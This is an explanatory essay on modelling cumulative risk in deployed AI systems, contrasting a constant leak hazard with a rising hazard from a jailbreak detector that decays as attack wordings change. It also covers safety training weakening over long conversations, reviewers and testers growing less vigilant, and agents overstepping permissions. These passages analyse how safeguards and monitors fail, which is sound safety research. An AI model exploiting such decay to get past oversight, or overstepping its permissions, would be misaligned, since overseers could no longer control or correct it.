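# Cumulative risk in deployed AI systems: comparing a constant hazard with one that rises as a safeguard decays

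## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and the choice of clock

Cumulative risk is the chance that a harmful event happens at least once within a stated period. It depends on how intense the danger is at each moment and how long the exposure lasts, so a mild danger that persists for two years may carry more cumulative risk than an intense one that lasts a week. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, traces the tools for separating intensity from duration to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable rates. Engineers now use these tools for machine parts and epidemiologists use them for disease, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI systems.

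A hypothetical company runs a chat assistant for the public. A fault in the software around the model may one day expose users' private conversations, and the chance of this is the same every month. The assistant also occasionally receives a request for help with something dangerous, worded to get past the model's safety training. A detector screens for such requests, but the company trained it only once, before launch. People keep inventing new wordings, so the detector misses a growing share of these requests. In this example, a leak and a missed request are equally bad.

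No single percentage can show which risk is greater. Suppose an assessor estimates a 21% chance of the leak over a year and a 5% chance of the missed request over the coming month. The first figure is about four times the second, but over the coming month the missed request has more than twice the leak's hazard. Epidemiologists therefore require anyone who reports a risk to give its time period, a rule that Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021) state in *Cancer outcomes research*. For the assistant, even the length of the period is not enough, because the ranking can reverse between the month after launch and the tenth month.

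### From a monthly rate to a probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for the instant and may change in the next. The rate applies only to units that have not yet had the event. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026), a study of hard-drive records from a storage company, gives an example: if 1,000 drives have reached a certain age and the yearly hazard at that age is 0.02, roughly 20 of them will fail within the year. Similarly, a hazard of 0.02 a month means about 20 events in a month among 1,000 identical deployments that have so far had none.

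If the hazard rate is the speedometer, the cumulative hazard is the odometer. It is the hazard rate added up over time:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

For a hazard that stays at λ, this is simply λt. The survival probability S(t), the chance of reaching time t without an event, follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The exponential comes from dividing the period into short slices of length Δ and multiplying the probabilities of no event in each slice. For one slice, that probability is about 1 − hΔ, which approaches exp(−hΔ) as the slices shrink. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the probability of no event in the whole period is exp(−H(t)). The probability of at least one event is therefore 1 − exp(−H(t)).

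The leak is the constant source, and we assume its hazard is 0.02 a month. Over 12 months its cumulative hazard is 0.24, and the probability of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−0.24), or 21%. Over 24 months the cumulative hazard doubles to 0.48, but the probability rises only to 38%.

Adding up the monthly percentages would have given 24% after one year, 48% after two and an impossible 120% after five, when the correct five-year probability is 70%. Simple addition overstates the risk because it keeps applying the 2% to deployments that have already had a leak. Of 1,000 deployments, about 20 have a leak in the first month. By the start of the twelfth, only about 800 are still without one, so the same hazard produces about 16 first leaks. The error is small while the total is small. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, gives the example of a catastrophe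 hazard of 1% a month, which over a year produces a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Cumulative hazards, unlike probabilities, add from month to month. The probability of at least one event, 1 − exp(−H), always rises with the cumulative hazard H, so the source with the larger H over a period is also more likely to have produced an event. Most comparisons can therefore use H, with only the final results converted to percentages.

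### What counts as an event, and whether it can recur

The event must be defined before a hazard can be computed, and the definition is partly a matter of convention. NIST leaves the definition to the reliability engineer and the customer. The failures in Amer and Long's drive study include drives that the company removed because it judged them likely to fail, so a more cautious operator with the same hardware would record more failures.

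An AI developer has at least as much freedom in choosing which event to count. The event could be a dangerous request that gets past the detector, an answer with usable instructions, or actual harm to somebody. Only some missed requests yield a usable answer, and only some usable answers lead to harm, so the hazard is lower at each later step. A company that counted leaks only once a customer had suffered damage, but counted dangerous requests at the detector, would make the detector problem look worse simply because it counted the two at different stages. In the example here, the event is a dangerous request that the detector fails to stop, and the assumption of equal severity applies to that event.

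The calculation also depends on whether the event can recur. NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for the first failure of items that nobody repairs, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for systems that fail, return to service and can fail again. If leaks can recur, and each leaves the rate unchanged, the naive sum of 24 months at 0.02 a month correctly gives the average number of leaks, 0.48. The chance of at least one leak is lower, at 38%, because some deployments have several. In practice a serious incident seldom leaves the rate unchanged, since the company patches the fault or withdraws the product, so the chance of at least one event is usually the safer figure to compute.

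### Choosing the clock

A hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of exposure, which can be measured in calendar months or in something else, such as hours of use. NIST gives the example of fuel pumps whose lifetimes are measured in hours of use. If the pumps run 800 hours a year, about 30% fail within five years. If the same pumps ran 1,600 hours a year, the formula would give 63% over the same five years.

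Studies of AI systems use several clocks. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, count turns in a conversation. They asked nine language models questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and followed up with as many as eight prompts designed to talk the model out of it. The event is the first wrong answer. A conversation that reaches the eighth turn without one is "censored", meaning that the researchers know only that it lasted at least that long. Because turns are discrete, the hazard h is a probability for each turn, and survival is the product of 1 − h over the turns. A hazard of 0.02 per turn would give a 15% chance of a wrong answer within eight turns. Other researchers time an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) by the minutes a human would need for the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines this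 practice.

A clock can also count attempts. Many evaluations report the share of runs in which an agent oversteps its permissions within a fixed number of attempts. Bouke (2026) points out in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that this share is not a hazard per attempt. If the agent oversteps in 10% of runs within 50 attempts, the hazard may be a steady rate of about 0.2% per attempt, or it may be 10% on the first attempt and zero afterward. Raising the limit to 500 attempts would make overstepping far more likely in the first case but would not change its probability in the second.

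For the company with the chat assistant, the clock matters most when use grows. Suppose the leak hazard is constant at two in a million per conversation and the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, which gives a hazard of 0.02 a month. If use then grows by 10% every month, the hazard reaches 0.057 in the twelfth month, and the probability of a leak within the year is 35% instead of 21%, although no conversation has become riskier. Nobody could tell this growth in use from a decaying safeguard by looking at monthly incident counts alone.

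Changing the clock does not change the probability for a given stretch of operation. The year contains about 214,000 conversations, and a hazard of two in a million for each gives a cumulative hazard of 0.43, the same as the sum over the months. Nor does it change which of two sources is more intense at a given moment, because the conversion multiplies both hazards by the same factor. But a rate per month cannot be compared directly with a rate per conversation. Gan faces this problem with two catastrophe hazards, one that accrues for every month a model of a given capability is in use and one that accrues for every unit of capability gained in training. During a pause in development, only the first continues to accrue. Gan converts the second to calendar time by multiplying the hazard per unit of capability by the pace at which capability grows, just as one multiplies a risk per conversation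 by the number of conversations a month.

It is also easy to miscount time at risk. In some malaria trials, researchers leave out the days on which a treatment makes a person temporarily immune. *Evaluation of the impact of disease prevention measures* contrasts this with a vaccine trial in Mozambique that left out children's absences from the study area, when they may well have been susceptible but nobody was observing them. Similarly, a company's AI assistant poses no risk in weeks when it is switched off, but it poses the usual risk in weeks when it ran and the logs were lost. The company leaves those unlogged weeks out when it estimates the rate but includes them when it forecasts the total risk.

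### Two sources in one system

When two sources threaten the same system independently, the chance of escaping both is the product of the two survival probabilities. Multiplying exp(−H₁) by exp(−H₂) gives exp(−(H₁ + H₂)), so the hazards add. This holds for any shape of hazard, rising or flat. But independence is an assumption, and it may be impossible to test from records. Amer and Long note that each drive in their data fails once and that the mechanism is never recorded. In an AI company, a cut in security staff could easily raise both hazards together, so they would not be independent.

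An event from one source can also prevent anyone from observing the other. If a leak forces the company to close the assistant, nobody will learn when the detector would have missed its first dangerous request. Kalager and colleagues distinguish two probabilities for the same problem in medicine, where a woman may die of something else before she is diagnosed with breast cancer. The real-world probability counts only the diagnoses that happen, while the hypothetical one assumes that nobody dies of another cause first.

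The gap can be noticeable. If a second steady source has a hazard of 0.03 a month, then over a year the leak alone would have a 21% chance of causing an event and the second source alone 30%. Together they give a 45% chance of at least one event, made up of an 18% chance that the leak comes first and a 27% chance that the other source does. The leak's figure falls from 21% to 18% even though the software has not improved. The hypothetical figure for each source acting alone is therefore better for comparing the two, because it does not depend on the other source. A company that wants to know how likely it is to have any serious incident needs the combined 45%.

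### The running example

The hazard from missed requests is the one that rises as the detector ages. It depends on how often dangerous requests arrive (the demand rate, μ) and on the chance that the detector, at age t, fails to stop one (the miss probability, p(t)). The miss probabilities come from *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), in which Piet, Chow and colleagues trained a detector once and tested it on later "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. The other inputs are illustrative round numbers and don't describe a real product.

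| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of the constant source, λ | 0.02 a month | illustrative |
| Demand rate, μ | one dangerous attempt a month | illustrative |
| Miss probability of the new detector | 0.2% | measured by Piet and colleagues |
| Miss probability after nine months | 5.5% | measured by Piet and colleagues |
| Severity of the two events | equal | assumed |

The demand rate is held fixed so that all growth in the hazard comes from the detector rather than from increased use.

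With one attempt a month, the rising source starts at a hazard of 0.002 a month, a tenth of the constant source's. Nine months later its hazard is 0.055, nearly three times the constant source's, and the combined hazard has risen from 0.022 to 0.075. The rising source's hazard therefore overtook the constant source's at some point in those nine months, but the two endpoints are not enough to determine which source has the higher cumulative hazard by then. The constant source's cumulative hazard is 0.18, a probability of 16%. The rising source's is little more than 0.018, or 2%, if the detector held up almost to the end and then failed abruptly, and close to 0.495, or 39%, if it failed almost at once.

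## When a constant hazard is a fair model, and how it fails

In the running example, the leak has a hazard of 0.02 in every month, and all the figures for the constant source depend on that. A constant hazard follows from a simple account of how an event happens, and anyone using one should check whether that account fits the system.

### Independent trials and memorylessness

Suppose each conversation has the same small probability q of causing the faulty software to leak, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all pass without a leak is then (1 − q)ⁿ. For small q, this is very close to exp(−qn), by the same approximation used to derive the survival formula. With m conversations a month, n = mt after t months, so the survival curve is approximately exp(−qmt), which corresponds to a constant hazard λ = qm.

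Under a constant hazard, a system that has run without failure is neither safer than a new one nor overdue for a failure. If it has already lasted t months, its chance of lasting another s months is exp(−λ(t + s)) / exp(−λt) = exp(−λs), which doesn't depend on t. An assistant that has run for two years without a leak has a 21% chance of one in its third year, the same as a new assistant has in its first. The median wait for a leak is ln 2 / 0.02, or about 35 months, both for a new assistant and for one that has already run 35 months without a leak.

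The constant-hazard model fails if the probability per trial drifts, as it does for the ageing detector, or if trials influence one another. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each failure and a chatbot whose regenerated answer depends on its earlier ones. In such cases the tenth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first, so a rate measured on first attempts is a poor estimate of the risk on later ones.

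### A half-life for AI agents

The best-documented attempt to fit a constant hazard to AI systems concerns agents failing to complete tasks, usually in software, rather than harm in deployment. Such a failure may hurt nobody, but the case is useful here because researchers have tested the assumption of a constant hazard more rigorously on these data than on any record of AI incidents.

METR, a research nonprofit, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of success rate against human time and reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that an exponential curve with one parameter fits about as well as METR's curve, which has two. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that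 a human would need for the task, so its 50% time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

Ord's rationale resembles the argument for the leak. If a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task, the subtasks' success probabilities multiply. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

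A constant hazard also implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord put within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for that model. Ord called all this only suggestive and ran no formal comparison of the two curves. Human performance looked different. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, where a constant hazard would put them near 6%.

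In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k. The hazard falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were near 0.6 for most AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

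Changing k matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the expected success rate on a two-hour task from 25% to 35%, but lowers it on a 15-minute task from 84% to 74%. The 99% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds.

Even that last figure depends on choosing the Weibull. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, also has two parameters and fits the data slightly better. Ord points out that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and that the data give no ground for choosing between them. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. Assessing rare harms depends on this part of the curve, where failures are few, so the choice of formula can change the answer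 twentyfold.

### How a mixture produces a falling hazard

The average hazard over a set of tasks can fall with time even if each task has a constant hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the half-life paper, noting that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. The same effect appears whenever data from units of different fragility are pooled, because the fragile ones fail first.

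Suppose 800 of 1,000 chat assistant deployments have a leak hazard of 0.005 a month, and the other 200 have a hazard of 0.08 a month because somebody configured the software badly. Each deployment's hazard stays constant, and the average at launch is 0.02, as in the running example.

| Months since launch | Sturdy deployments without a leak | Fragile deployments without a leak | Average hazard of those left | Share with a leak so far | Share if all had a hazard of 0.02 |
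|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 0.020 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 753 | 77 | 0.012 | 17% | 21% |
| 24 | 710 | 29 | 0.008 | 26% | 38% |
| 36 | 668 | 11 | 0.006 | 32% | 51% |

The fragile deployments are a fifth of the total but account for 123 of the 170 first leaks in the first year. By month 24 they make up only 4% of the deployments that have not yet leaked, so the average hazard has dropped by 60%. If the company launched another 1,000 deployments from the same mix, their average hazard would start at 0.02 per month again. An analyst who saw only the pooled record might mistakenly conclude that the software matures with use.

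Selection can even hide deterioration. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) models a population in which every member's hazard grows as a power of time, with the scale of that hazard spread evenly across members from zero to some maximum. The population's hazard still falls in the long run. This result requires some members to have hazards arbitrarily close to zero, and it fails if the individual hazards grow exponentially. A company with many deployments could therefore see a falling rate of first incidents among the deployments that remain, even as every detector decays.

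*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) documents the mixture effect in real data, though the event it tracks is a welcome one, a language model's first correct answer to a mathematics problem. Models made many attempts at each of 128 problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt so far had failed shrank exponentially, as a constant hazard per attempt implies. Over the whole set, the shortfall in the average success rate shrank much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a small fraction of very hard problems stayed unsolved. The paper proves that this slow decline requires enough problems with success probabilities close to zero. In a second data set, on repeated attempts to defeat models' safety training, the attempts succeeded against one model on every prompt within the permitted number of tries.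 With no resistant prompts to slow the average down, that model's curve did not follow a power law.

A constant hazard can still be a fair model when risk differs between units, depending on whether the same unit faces the danger repeatedly. Davidov and colleagues define "time-to-unsafe-sampling" as the number of responses a model gives to one prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent, the probability of an unsafe response is constant for each prompt but varies between prompts. If one prompt draws an unsafe response once in 100 samples on average and another once in 10,000, a user who picks one of them at random and submits it 100 times has a 32% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response. The chance is 40% if the user picks again at random before each submission.

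In the first case, a run of safe responses suggests that the user has the safer prompt, so the expected hazard falls. In the second case, every submission has the same average risk of about 0.5%, regardless of earlier responses. A public assistant is closer to the second case because its traffic mixes many prompts every month. Its hazard per conversation can stay constant even if some prompts are a hundred times as risky as others, as long as the mix does not change.

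A single average rate is unsuitable when someone resubmits the same prompt, and Davidov and colleagues instead predict a separate safe number of samples for each prompt. They tested this on 99,442 sentences from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was given the first half of each sentence and generated about 30 million completions in all, and an automatic classifier labelled the toxic ones. The calibrated predictions held for close to the intended 90% of prompts. That guarantee applies to prompts on average, so a company could not select the prompts with the most reassuring predictions and expect 90% of those predictions to hold. The test also relied on the classifier instead of human judgement, because people could not have reviewed that many completions.

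### Repeated runs of the same task

Ord notes in the Lindy paper that repeating an experiment on a single object can distinguish a truly falling hazard from a mixture. METR's agents attempted most tasks several times, so this test is possible with their data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* first shows why the ordinary success curve cannot distinguish the two. In simulated data where every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. That is a little below the 0.6 typical of Hamilton's AI models, so his result might arise even if no agent's hazard ever fell during a task.

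The test compares two short runs with one long one. Suppose an agent attempts a ten-minute task twice. If its hazard is constant, the two runs carry as much risk as a single twenty-minute task, so its chance of succeeding at both should equal its success rate on twenty-minute tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, the two runs are riskier than one twenty-minute task because the agent goes through the dangerous opening minutes twice, and the single task that matches their combined risk is longer than twenty minutes. If the hazard rises, the matching task is shorter than twenty minutes because neither short run reaches the more dangerous later stretch. In the Weibull model, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the short one.

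This comparison gives no support to a falling hazard on METR's data, because no model's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. In the older of METR's two public data sets, all five of the most capable models had intervals entirely above 1, even when the analysis compared only runs launched at different times. For GPT-5, the estimate implies that two ten-minute runs were about as demanding as one task of a little over twelve minutes. The results from the newer data set are less clear. Three of five leading models had intervals above 1 when the analysis compared only runs launched at different times, and none of ten did when it included only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts.

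The result depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that runs do not share a technical fault, since runs that did would succeed or fail together, which would look like a rising hazard. The comparison of runs launched at different times is stronger evidence for this reason. The result also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

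Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because timed attempts were missing or unusable. A k above 1 could therefore mean that errors compound as an agent works, or only that difficulty grows faster than human time. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

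The evidence so far doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The hazard within each task could still be constant, and for the strongest models there are signs that it rises.

### A rate that is constant but unknown

A single system can also seem to have a falling hazard if nobody knows its rate. So far the calculations have treated 0.02 a month as known. Suppose instead that the leak hazard is constant but the assessor is unsure of its value, and expresses that uncertainty as a gamma distribution with shape 1 and mean 0.02. This distribution, also called exponential, makes rates near zero the most plausible and higher rates steadily less so. The blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) traces its use for an unknown hazard to Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), a paper on how people value delayed rewards. A reward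 that may vanish at a known constant rate should lose value exponentially with delay, but in experiments people behave as though the hazard fell with time, and uncertainty about the rate can produce that pattern.

To forecast the leak, the assessor averages the survival curve exp(−λt) over all the rates that λ might have:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) · (1/0.02) exp(−λ/0.02) dλ = 1 / (1 + 0.02t)

The predictive cumulative hazard that matches this averaged curve is therefore ln(1 + 0.02t). At 12 months it is 0.215, compared with 0.24 for a known rate, and the probability of a leak is 19% instead of 21%. The gap widens to 32% against 38% after two years and 55% against 70% after five. Uncertainty around a fixed mean always lowers the probability of a leak, because the possible low rates raise the chance of survival more than the equally weighted high rates lower it.

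The predictive hazard at time t is 0.02 / (1 + 0.02t), which drops from 0.020 at launch to 0.016 after a year without a leak. It drops even though the software has not improved, because a quiet year is more likely if the rate is low, so the assessor now gives lower rates more weight. In the words of Ord's Lindy paper, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." The forecast is therefore not memoryless, even though the system itself still is, whatever its true rate.

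Assessors should treat a change in the system differently from a change in their beliefs about it. If the company repairs the fault, the hazard falls for everyone, including people who don't know about the repair. If all that happens is a year without an incident, an assessor who already knew the rate from thousands of identical deployments would have no reason to revise it. If the company replaces the software with a new version of equally uncertain quality, the forecast returns to 0.02, because the year without an incident was evidence about the old version.

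The forecast also depends on whether the assessor's "best guess" of 0.02 is a mean or a median. In this distribution, if 0.02 is the mean, the median is 0.014 and the forecast is lower than under the simple constant model. If 0.02 is the median, the mean is 0.029 and the predictive cumulative hazard at 12 months is 0.297, higher than the 0.24 for a known rate. The running example avoids the ambiguity by treating the constant source's rate as known.

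## How safeguards lose effect: the measurements

Modeling the rising source requires a miss probability for every age of the safeguard, while the constant source requires only one number. Researchers can measure these probabilities directly by presenting known dangerous inputs to the same safeguard at several ages and counting the misses. Most of the evidence on AI safeguards is less direct. Companies announce that a protection has weakened or improved, often without giving a rate. Studies of human reviewers tend to count approvals, which rise when reviewers become careless but also when the work improves.

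Safeguards also lose effect over different timescales. A detector becomes less effective over months as people invent new attacks, while a model's safety training may weaken within a single conversation. People who approve an AI agent's actions may lose concentration within one working session. A monitor can become inadequate as soon as a company replaces the monitored model with a more capable one.

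### Detectors facing new attacks

The miss probabilities in the running example come from a detector that Piet and colleagues tested on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained it on the first month and left it unchanged for the remaining nine. Over that time its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. AI companies were training their models to resist known jailbreaks, so people switched to wordings less and less like those in the training month.

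The miss rate also depends on how strict the detector is. The detector scores every prompt, and its operator sets the score at which it blocks. The 5.5% miss rate applies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the detector wrongly blocks one benign query in 1,000. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the same detector misses 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. With one attempt a month, the rising source's hazard after nine months would then be 0.025 instead of 0.055, close to the constant source's 0.02.

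These figures are based on few misses. The data contain about 390 jailbreaks in an average month, so 0.2% is roughly one missed prompt and 5.5% is roughly 21. Piet and colleagues ran this test once and give no margin of error. They repeated a related test ten times with different random seeds, and the unchanged detector missed an average of 4.2% over the whole nine months, give or take 2 points. That average is closer to the final rate than to the initial one, so much of the decay may have come early. But a steady rise would average about 2.9%, which is also within the margin.

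Retraining removed nearly all of the decay. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained its successor on all the labels collected. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, matching the rate with correct labels for every prompt. In the final month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining. Nobody had to label prompts by hand after the first month, because the attacks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise almost all of the next week's attacks.

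Self-labelling can also make a detector worse. In another test, the researchers trained the first version on only one week of labelled data and accepted 1% false positives. The detector that retrained weekly on its own labels then missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for one that was never retrained and 0.2% for one retrained on correct labels. Each version's mistakes become training data for the next, so later versions repeat the errors of a weak first version.

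A sudden change in the attacks would be harder to deal with than slow drift. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack absent from the dataset. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer from a model, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. If such attacks became popular, the miss probability could jump to nearly 90%, and the detector would label most of them as benign when it next retrained.

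The same study includes a monitor whose performance stayed constant across the dataset. It checks whether a prompt makes a model answer requests that it should refuse, and ignores the prompt's wording. It caught 51% of one kind of computer-generated attack and 79% of the other. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. At the same false-positive rate, the ageing detector missed 2.5% of all jailbreaks in its last month. It therefore still had the lower miss rate after nine months of decay, although the two rates cover slightly different sets of jailbreaks.

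Piet and colleagues partly simulated the timing of the attacks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where users shared prompts and voted on them. The researchers drew ten a day from 76 distinct templates, favouring those with many votes or rapidly rising vote counts, and combined each with a harmful request. The measured decay therefore depends on which prompts were popular on one website in 2023, and a real product may receive a different mix. Because the same templates recur, the 21 or so misses in the last month may come from only a few of them.

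The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't tailor their prompts to it. An attacker who could try different wordings until one got through would probably find a gap in much less than nine months. Every attack fits in a single message, so the results don't measure how well a safeguard works as a conversation goes on.

### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an August statement about users in distress, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a person first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The statement includes no failure rates and no number of messages after which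 the problem appears.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. OpenAI also said that the new version was safer and that its safety held up better over long conversations. The risk therefore appears to be lower and to grow more slowly from turn to turn, although OpenAI ran the tests itself.

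OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further gain in internal tests of long conversations. Safe responses became 50% more frequent when the user was at risk of suicide or self-harm, and 16% more frequent when the danger was to other people. These percentages are hard to convert into a miss probability without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters.

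The safeguard has improved from one version to the next, over months, but it may still weaken with every turn of a single conversation. It returns to full strength when the user opens a new chat. A company with many users has conversations of all lengths at any time, so decay by turn doesn't make its monthly hazard rise as long as the mix of lengths stays the same. If conversations became twice as long, the hazard per conversation would more than double, because the added turns would be the riskier ones.

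Starting a new chat has a disadvantage too, because the model can no longer see earlier warning signs. OpenAI therefore introduced short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In its tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

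The best source for an actual hazard per turn is a study in which Li and colleagues tried to talk nine models out of correct answers. The failure they recorded was a wrong answer to an academic question, which is much milder than an unsafe reply, but their data cover 36,951 turns. They measured how far each prompt moved in meaning from the one before, using software that converts text into lists of numbers. Abrupt shifts raised the hazard sharply. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, each one-unit increase in this distance multiplied the hazard by about 4.7.

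Drift that accumulated over the whole conversation was, by contrast, associated with a lower hazard. In conversations with more of it, the expected time to the first wrong answer was 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually. They found the same pattern with two kinds of statistical model and take this as evidence that it is real.

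Selection could produce the same pattern. Accumulated drift can only grow as a conversation continues, and conversations that continue without an error tend to be those in which the model's answer was stable from the start. These conversations would then accumulate the most drift, much as the deployments least likely to fail come to dominate a population after a year. Agreement between two statistical models does not rule this out, because both use the same conversations. Another result in the paper also conflicts with the pattern. Conversations in the top quarter for accumulated drift lasted a median of 4.2 turns before the first wrong answer, while low-risk conversations lasted at least 7.8.

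The finding on abrupt shifts is easier to use because an operator can see a shift as it happens. Li and colleagues turned their best model into an alarm and tested it on 140 held-out conversations. It gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. The risk in a conversation thus depends on what the user does as well as on how long the conversation lasts.

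### Human reviewers

Many companies rely on people to check what AI agents do, and people's attention can also fade. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI coding agents. The reviews spanned seven months of 2025 and came from 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. From the earlier to the later part of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

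Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, either. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues think reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

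That last argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something to fix, so better code would produce fewer comments even if they read every line. The code may have improved, since all the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of its quality. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time is probably waiting, so it doesn't show how carefully reviewers read. The study shows that reviewers stopped less code over time, but it's unknown whether they missed more problems.

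Measuring how well people catch dangerous actions requires showing them actions known to be dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a commercial reason to run such a test. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, and the company wanted to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives an approval rate of 97%. This figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% were unwise.

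The better evidence is a test that the vendor blog Hyrax describes in its account of the change. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat through the session. The software developer Willison points out that it would still have missed 11%. A flat rate within one session also can't show that the check will stay effective over months, the timescale on which Piet and colleagues' detector decayed.

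The testers' vigilance fell by about 70%, but this raised the hazard only a little, because the hazard depends on the share of dangerous commands they miss, which rose by about a seventh, from 83% to 95%. Their low starting point was a bigger problem than fatigue. The jailbreak detector's miss rate, by contrast, grew more than 27-fold. Decay matters much only if a safeguard starts out good, because a poor one has little protection to lose.

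Experienced users may supervise agents differently without supervising them less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

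This is the most hopeful evidence on human supervision, but some of the increase would occur even without better judgement. Users who switch off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt it instead. The reasons for interruptions are also mostly mundane. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. From the start, people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up early. None of these figures measures how many dangerous actions the users caught.

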